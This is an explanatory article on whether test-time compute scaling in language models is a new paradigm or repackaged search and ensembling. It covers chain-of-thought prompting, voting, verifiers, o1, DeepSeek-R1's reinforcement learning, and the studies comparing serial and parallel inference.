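# Is test-time compute scaling a new paradigm or repackaged search and ensembling?

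## What is test-time compute scaling, and what did o1 add to older methods?

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A language model writes one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes computation, so the simplest way to use more compute on a question is to let the model write more. Test-time compute scaling means improving performance by using more compute on each question in this way. The extra compute can go into one longer attempt (serial scaling) or many independent attempts (parallel scaling).

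Test-time compute scaling became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to write out long stretches of working before it answers. OpenAI and its researcher Noam Brown, who had earlier built poker programs, presented this as a new way to scale, alongside larger models and more training data. But researchers had already been using extra computation on language models' answers for about three years.

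### Older ways of spending it

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. In the talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI Forum, 2024), OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled trying the idea on the company's GPT-3 model in 2021. He asked how many kilos of potatoes a shop sells if it sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilos. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When told to think first, it wrote down 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and got the correct total of 322.

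*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its name. The researchers put eight worked examples into the prompt, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, more than doubled for the largest models. Models much below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gained nothing. In a control experiment, the researchers had the model replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. It did about as well as it did with no chain of thought, which showed that extra tokens did not help unless they contained the reasoning steps.

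Best-of-n, the parallel counterpart, samples n answers and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that judges whether a proposed answer is right, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a trained scoring model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a verifier and used it to pick among 100 solutions per problem. They cite a storytelling system from 2020 that already ranked samples. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain they equated with a 30-fold increase in model size. The smaller model takes less computation to train, but 100 samples from it take over three times the arithmetic of one equally long sample from the larger model, before counting the verifier's own work. In a subsection headed "Test Time Compute", they reported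 that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's competitive-programming system, pushed sampling much further. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) sampled up to a million programs per problem and ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. They then grouped the remaining programs by behaviour and submitted at most ten, starting with the largest group. In simulated contests on the Codeforces site, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3% of entrants. On a validation set, the best version solved 21.0% of problems with a thousand samples each, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. Each gain took ten times as many samples, and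 Li and colleagues wrote that the costs "quickly become prohibitive".

Unlike programs, most questions don't come with tests, and the way to choose among sampled answers that takes the least computation is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting for chains of thought and described it as a "self-ensemble", after the old machine-learning practice of combining several models' predictions. Voting over 40 sampled chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no extra training and no verifier. The method needs answers that can be matched against each other, so it works better for arithmetic than for essays.

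Voting has a ceiling, and a little algebra shows where it lies. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given question succeeds. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, a quantity researchers call pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose the right answer turns up in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and assorted other errors make up the rest. Ten attempts then contain a right answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Yet the more samples vote, the more surely the vote settles on the wrong answer, because that is the most common one. A perfect verifier would bring out the 97%; voting would bring out the mistake. (For a whole benchmark, researchers average pass@k over the questions. Plugging a measured success rate into the formula gives too low a figure, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating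 Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out. Their corrected estimate from n samples, c of them right, is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.)

Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text, shows both the benefit and the limit of voting. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) raised its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3% by voting over 64 samples. More samples added almost nothing. The mid-sized Minerva scored 43.4% by voting over 256 samples, but at least one of the 256 had the right final answer on 84.5% of problems. Some of those answers were lucky guesses after bad reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure was still above 68% without them. So for roughly a quarter of the benchmark, the model produced a sound solution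 that voting did not select.

Tree search chooses earlier, among partial solutions. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023), a language model proposes several next steps and rates each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and a standard search algorithm expands the promising ones. The paper's main example was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 review, reports that tree search beat chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting on all of the paper's three tasks, and that the search visited about 70 nodes of the tree for a Game of 24 puzzle. Yao and colleagues had chosen tasks on which the simpler methods struggle.

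A month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, described these methods in a single framework. Extra computation can improve the attempts themselves, for instance by having the model revise its last answer, or it can improve the choice among attempts. They sorted MATH problems into five levels by how difficult the model found them and picked the best mixture of methods for each level. Serial revision worked best on easy problems, where the first try was usually close, while harder problems needed some parallel sampling to try different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the performance of best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

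They also asked when a small model with extra test-time compute beats a model 14 times larger that answers once, given the same total budget for training and use. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one may spend

$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

times its normal computation per question, where the two D's count the tokens used in training and the tokens generated over the model's working life. With M = 14 and six times as many training tokens as generated ones, the allowance comes to roughly 250-fold. When generated tokens outnumber training tokens 22 to 1, it shrinks to 16-fold. So the answer depends on how heavily people will use the model, and it depends on the questions too: the small model won on easy and medium problems, and on the hardest ones extra test-time compute did very little. One further detail bears on o1. Simply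 asking existing models to revise their work did not produce useful revisions, so Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune a model to do it.

Work on search methods continued after o1. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with search tuned to the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, a 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on a 500-problem version of MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1.

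### Brown's argument from poker and Go

Brown came to test-time compute through his work on games, as his slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture recount (Brown, in *RL for LLMs*). Research labs used to enter poker programs in an annual competition, which became a contest of scale. In 2015 his group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per 100 hands. The group then added planning during play, so that the program could work out a better strategy for its current situation. In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting the program think for about 20 seconds on a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Libratus, the program that played the 2017 rematch, won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

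Thinking time also mattered in Go. Soon after o1's release, Brown said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably weaker than the best humans without that time. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was superhuman when it used search but far from it otherwise. But AlphaGo's search method, which explores possible continuations of the game, does not work for poker, and neither game's method carries over to prose or algebra. Brown therefore asks on his slide, "Is there a general way to scale inference compute in LLMs?" He gives prompted chains of thought and majority voting as early attempts, notes that voting "flatlines before 100 samples", and then turns to o1.

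This argument gives a reason to look for an equivalent of Go's search in language, but it can't show that one exists. A Go program can simulate a sequence of moves exactly and determine who won at the end, which isn't generally possible in language.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the best measurement of the trade-off between training and test-time computation in games. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game that gets harder as the board grows. The training used AlphaZero, an algorithm in which a network plays itself with the help of a tree search and learns from the games. Jones then varied the size of the search during evaluation. Ten times more training computation made up for about fifteen times less test-time computation, until no search was left. For any one network, larger searches improved play, but the gains eventually levelled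 off.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. At the suggestion of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Jones noted that the same win rate results if each side draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins, which is a simple form of best-of-n. Jones treated the agreement as a coincidence pending tests on other games.

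Google DeepMind's work in this area also goes back to AlphaGo, which it built. Two of AlphaCode's joint first authors, Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, had worked on AlphaZero, and three of the four people who wrote the Snell paper were at the company. In 2025 it released Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model that pursues several lines of reasoning at once and can combine them. Google calls this "parallel thinking", so it has been open about the similarity to sampling and selection.

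### What OpenAI reported for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts, and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI plotted both results against computation on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps along the axis represent equal multiples of computation, as in AlphaCode's curves. Models trained this way to write long chains of thought are now called reasoning models.

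Ahmed El-Kishky, another speaker at OpenAI Forum, said that the chains were longer and of higher quality than prompted ones, and that the model went back to fix mistakes or switched approaches. Brown told Sequoia Capital that his colleagues had long discussed how to build in such backtracking. He said it appeared almost by itself once they let the model think for longer, which they had tried mainly as a baseline.

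The headline scores came from the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. With one sample per problem o1 averaged 74%. Voting over 64 samples brought 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function brought 93%. In other words, OpenAI stacked majority voting and best-of-n on top of the trained chain of thought, in the same announcement that introduced it. Its appendix allows a comparison with GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model, on the AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

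| Model | AIME, one sample | AIME, vote over 64 | GPQA, one sample | GPQA, vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the AIME from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single sample. Voting over GPT-4o's answers therefore could not reproduce what o1 was doing. The reason can't be determined from the table, because o1 had a great deal of extra training and OpenAI did not report how many tokens either model used.

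For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI used a method close to AlphaCode's. A version of o1 trained further on programming sampled many candidate solutions for each problem, and the system chose 50 to submit based on the public tests, model-written tests and a learned score. It scored 213 points, compared with 156 for submitting at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Repeated sampling is still in use with reasoning models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which studies three open reasoning models, uses a vote over 16 samples as its baseline.

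Others soon took up the idea. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, presented test-time scaling as a third scaling law after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and post-training. Nvidia sells the chips that do the computing and would benefit if every answer needed more of it, which is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. He listed test-time compute among the possible successors, along with agents and synthetic data. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown says that he and Sutskever both thought a further paradigm was necessary before o1 existed, but that only Sutskever thought it might not be hard to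 find.

### Three claims in one phrase

El-Kishky called o1 a "revolutionary new paradigm", and that phrase runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

Test-time compute scaling predates o1. Sampling, voting, re-ranking and written-out reasoning all existed at least two years earlier. o1's most likely new contribution is the large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to manage a long chain of reasoning by itself, though Snell and colleagues had already trained a model to revise its answers on a far smaller scale.

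Another claim is that o1's approach achieves what older techniques cannot with the same amount of compute. Critics such as François Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati challenge this claim when they describe o1 as a kind of search. The AIME scores cannot settle the dispute because the training and the number of tokens changed together.

The last claim is that the method works in general. Brown's case depends mostly on this claim, because a method that works only on problems with checkable answers would be closer to poker planning than he hoped. OpenAI's evidence in September 2024 came mostly from mathematics, programming and science questions. When it asked human raters to compare answers to open-ended prompts, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that depended on language.

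## Is a long chain of thought just search or voting in another form?

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, so the early argument over whether o1 was a kind of search relied mostly on guesswork. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 averaged 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with one sample per problem, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1.

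### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. It used reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning. The prompt told the model to reason before answering but did not specify what the reasoning should contain. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known answer in mathematics or by running test cases on code. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did following the required format. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

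An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns the rewards into changes to the model. It gives each attempt i in a group of G a score, the advantage, by comparing its reward r with the rewards of the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, no attempt beats the average and the question teaches the model nothing about getting answers right. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

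$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

Here ρ is the probability of attempt o on question q under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. J increases when above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change any one attempt's probability too much in a single update, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Each attempt gets one score for its outcome, and its steps are not scored separately.

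Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in total. R1-Zero's average score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent as the model went back over its own steps. The released R1 added training on written examples and another round of reinforcement learning, largely to make its output readable and to make the model useful outside mathematics and code.

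DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's method and dropped it. The team had the model break answers into parts, ran a tree search over those parts, and used a second network, a value model, to estimate which partial answers were promising. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when the team capped the number at each point, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. The value model, which limits how good the search can be, was also hard to train well. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could help at answer time with a value model trained in advance, but the team could not get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches. DeepSeek added that this failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

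R1 answers a question by writing one text from beginning to end, with no outside program to keep a list of partial solutions, score them or decide which to extend. But within that text the model may try an approach, check it, reject it and go back, and DeepSeek refers to "in-context search abilities". Whether this counts as search depends on whether "search" means a program or a behaviour.

### The case that it is search

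François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, made the best-known case for the first meaning. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid and its transformed version, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 Chollet reported that o3, the successor to o1, had scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Chollet said he was speculating about the mechanism, but suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, each a sort of program in plain language, guided by an evaluator model, perhaps much as in AlphaZero. He called this deep learning-guided program search.

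OpenAI staff denied it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 without any search program, which makes the denial easy to believe, though it doesn't show what OpenAI did.

Chollet's numbers do show a simpler kind of search. The 6-sample run used about 33 million tokens and the 1,024-sample run about 5.7 billion, or roughly 55,000 tokens per sample in both. The chains in the larger run were no longer than those in the smaller one, so the extra 12 points came from the old parallel method of taking more samples and choosing among them. This doesn't settle what happens inside each chain, and o3 scored 75.7% with only six chains per puzzle, though OpenAI had also trained that version on part of ARC's public training set.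 Chollet has since preferred the broader term "test-time adaptation", which in his 2025 talk *How We Get to AGI* included program search, models that retrain themselves on the puzzle they are solving, and models that compose a chain of thought for it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues that the search happens during training instead. In his view, language models do approximate retrieval, producing output that resembles what they have seen and may or may not be right. Pairing such a model with a verifier gives generate-and-test, one of the oldest methods in AI. He and his colleagues argued in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025) that reinforcement learning then compiles the verifier's signal into the model, so that its guesses pass the test more often. This describes GRPO well, because sampling 16 attempts and reinforcing the ones that pass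 is generate-and-test.

Kambhampati goes further and doubts that the intermediate text works as reasoning at all. To test this, his lab trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) from scratch to find paths through mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). Some models learned from a standard search algorithm's steps for each maze, followed by the solution. Others learned from the correct solution preceded by the steps for a different maze. The second group did about as well as the first, and better on some unfamiliar types of maze. Even the first group often produced invalid steps before a correct path.

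But a small network trained only on mazes may use its intermediate tokens quite differently from a large model trained on most of the written web. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Dacheng Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the results only partly support Kambhampati. Training on long chains that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by just 3.2%, but shuffling or deleting steps lowered it sharply. The order and connection of the steps mattered even where the details were wrong. Wei and colleagues' control experiment with rows of dots is also evidence against the idea that any filler would work, at least for models that reason only when prompted. Kambhampati's experiments are a good reason not to read a chain of thought as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, but they don't show that many short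 attempts could replace a long chain.

### Why serial steps can matter

That last question can be tested by giving one long attempt and many short ones the same budget and comparing the results. DeepSeek offers a first comparison. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o samples use more tokens than R1 does, yet voting over them barely helped. As in the o1 table, though, the two models were trained differently, so a fair comparison requires either a test on a single model or a proof.

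The case for serial computation is that each step can use the result of the one before. Someone following a path through an unfamiliar town has to reach the second junction before looking at the third. If a hundred people each walk only one block, they won't find a station several blocks away, even if they vote on where it is. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument. The model is given a shuffled list of links between points in a network, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to identify the one destination that is connected to the start.

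Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that a transformer can solve every such problem with one chain of thought whose length grows as a polynomial in the size of the network. Under the same assumption, a majority vote over any polynomial number of fixed-length chains does essentially no better than a coin toss. A fixed-depth network writing a fixed number of tokens can do only a shallow computation, and a majority vote over many shallow computations is still shallow.

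The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a simplified model in which each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. Take a network of d junctions in a row, where each junction leads to the next by a short route of length l and a long route of length 2l, and nothing at the junction shows which is which. A reasoner that guesses will walk about 1.5l per junction on average. Given slightly more than 2ld steps, it almost always arrives. Given a fraction δ less than 1.5ld, it needs better than average luck at junction after junction, and its chance of a right answer is at most

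$$\frac12+\exp\left(-\tfrac{3}{4}\,\delta^2 d\right)$$

Guessing between the two destinations would be right half the time. An attempt's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, so voting needs exponentially many attempts to identify the right answer. The short budget can still be longer than the shortest path, which has length ld. The attempts fail because they don't have enough steps to recover from wrong turns.

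Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on networks like these, with some dead ends added, and the results closely matched the theory. On five-junction networks, a model trained on full explorations, including wrong turns, always produced a valid route, while one trained only on shortest paths never did. Taking the best of many short attempts helped about as much as the tiny success rate of a single attempt predicts, and one longer chain did better for any fixed total of tokens. Three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. They needed about a thousand tokens to beat guessing, and voting was useless below that point. Above it, longer chains eventually brought smaller gains, and extra samples became the better use of tokens. The paper's claim is limited to this task, which was chosen to be serial.

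In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word in a list, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, only accuracy at each step. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one go, while R1, which was trained from the same base model, could do over a hundred. To test voting, the researchers sampled direct answers from Gemma3 12B until they had used as many tokens as its chain of thought. Voting was slightly more accurate than a single direct answer but far less accurate than the chain of thought. Gemma wrote its chain of thought because the prompt asked for one, so this tests serial working in general, not a model trained by reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues also note that voting competes much better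 in mathematics.

A longer chain has more chances to go wrong. If each step is right with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the probability that all t steps are right is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that probability falls to about half after 69 steps. Ordinary models did worse than this in the running-total task, because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make another. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think did not show this effect, even when the researchers filled the history with wrong answers.

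### Where short attempts win

Several experiments on real benchmarks favour parallel sampling. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. When a model finished, they deleted its final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let it continue, up to 40 times. The accuracy of QwQ and the smallest R1 model fell steadily, while that of the larger R1 models rose at first and then fluctuated. The models corrected a wrong answer less than 10% of the time and usually kept the answer they had. For the same number of tokens, independent samples were much more likely to include at least one right answer. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on the 2024 AIME with 32 parallel samples,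 but 30.0% when the same budget went into serial refinement.

Yet telling a model to continue after it has finished differs from letting it use a long chain that it has learned to write. The first chain in each of these experiments was already thousands of tokens long, and the failure came from an extension that the model's training had not prepared it for. Snell and colleagues had found the same problem with prompted revision. Training helped in the network-path experiments. A small model that had learned from short paths through three-junction networks produced valid routes 21% of the time. After four rounds of further training on its own successful attempts, it did so 92% of the time, and its chains had grown longer.

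Ma, He and colleagues (2025) report a harder result for the serial side in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They took the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and filled in its thinking section with one sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so the model went straight to a written solution. Limited to about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 51.3% this way and 28.9% with thinking cut off at the same length. On formal theorem proving, where the Lean proof checker acts as a perfect verifier, many short attempts matched full thinking with a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the delay. On a set of olympiad problems with no verifier, choosing among short attempts by the model's own confidence scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for full thinking.

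The result does not carry over to every benchmark. On the 2024 AIME, the best selection method that Ma and colleagues tried scored 50.0% using attempts of up to 3,500 tokens each, while DeepSeek reports 72.6% for the same model with one full-length attempt. Cutting a chain off partway also puts thinking at a disadvantage, because the model loses any conclusions it had not yet reached. The model that wrote the short solutions had also learned from R1's long chains. On the AIME it clearly beat an ordinary model of the same design even when it skipped the thinking, so some of the benefit must come from training rather than from the length of the text at answer time.

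Two methods can also use the same number of tokens but different amounts of computation. A transformer attends to all the earlier tokens, so a token late in a long chain takes more computation than one in a short attempt, and short attempts can run in parallel. Choosing among the attempts may take computation too. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that voting takes no extra model tokens, but asking a model to judge can take as much computation as generating another answer. Parallel sampling has more difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that after the easy problems are solved, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more samples, so further progress has to come from putting more computation into each answer.

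### One deep attempt or ten shallow ones

The broadest comparison on recent models is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The study tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The limit for each attempt was between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The model could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs it learned after each submission whether it was right. When the text grew too long, software replaced older parts of the work with a summary. A deep attempt here is a long series of chains of thought rather than a single chain, and on three of the benchmarks it also includes tool use.

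The researchers then asked what would have happened if the same total budget had gone to ten separate attempts with a tenth of the tokens each. They averaged the results over the six models:

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One deep attempt | Ten shallow attempts | Budget at which ten overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
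| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

Splitting the token budget across separate attempts helped a lot when the model answered questions from what it knew, but little when it had to use tools and build on earlier results. On the three benchmarks with tools, splitting the budget across ten attempts did better only near the maximum budget, when each attempt had enough tokens to make useful progress on its own.

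The scoring favours the shallow attempts because pass@10 gives credit if any of the ten answers is right, as if a perfect verifier had picked it out. The deep attempt also benefits somewhat, because any correct submission along the way counts. But the largest gains are on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a real user would have no test to run and could not easily tell which of ten answers to trust. The FrontierMath subset had only twelve problems, so the difference of 0.028 there is about a third of one problem.

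On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems in ten shallow attempts than in one deep one, even under the generous pass@10 scoring, and Opus 4.6 did the same on TerminalBench. If a long attempt were only a string of independent tries, splitting it into ten would not reduce the number of problems solved. The evidence is thin, with only twelve problems and six models, but it suggests that the newest models use the later part of a long attempt to build on the earlier part.

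## Does reinforcement learning add ability, or only make rare correct answers common?

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose fivefold during training. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve problems that its base model could not, or it may have only increased how often the model finds solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. If training only makes rare solutions common, a reasoning model is a substitute for sampling the base model many times and keeping the right answer. That would still be useful, because training happens once and every later question needs fewer samples. But it would support the critics, since the new paradigm would amount to best-of-n with most of the sampling done in advance.

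### Comparing base and trained models at large k

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They give the base model and the trained model the same problems and compare their scores as k grows. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems it can solve at all within that many attempts. If training added ability, the trained model should stay ahead at large k.

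A trained model can outscore its base model when each gets one attempt per problem but fall behind when they get more. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 95% of the time and B never. The trained model leads at pass@1, by 47.5% to 26%. With four attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, by 50.8% to 50.0%. At pass@256, the base model almost certainly solves both problems and scores over 99%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

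Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, starting from models already trained to follow instructions. The RLVR-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

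The lists of solved problems also suggest that reinforcement learning added little ability. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a coding benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the starting model also solved 19 of them. The test can detect added ability, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's written solutions, a method called distillation, scored higher than its base model across the whole curve.

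The narrowing seems to come with prolonged training. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and measured its pass@256 on MATH-500, the 500-problem version of MATH. It was 96.2% before training, 97.2% after 150 steps, 96.0% after 300 and 95.4% after 450. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

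### Sharpening the base model without training

If training only concentrates a model on solutions it already favours, then a better way of sampling the base model should work as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this, and their results are the strongest support for the view that the ability was there all along. A language model gives every complete text x a probability p(x). Karan and Du raised these probabilities to a power α and rescaled them to add up to one:

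$$p_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

A method called power sampling needs no training and no verifier. It samples texts in proportion to their original probability raised to a power α. The experiments used α = 4, so a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete texts, while lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to two texts with probability 0.3 each. With an exponent of 4, lowering the temperature weights the two words by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the second is picked about 84% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, and picks the first about 61% of the time because it leads to the most probable complete text.

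Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du used an approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point in its answer and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

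where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. After ten such rounds it writes the next 192 tokens. On MATH-500 this took about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
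| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Trained with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

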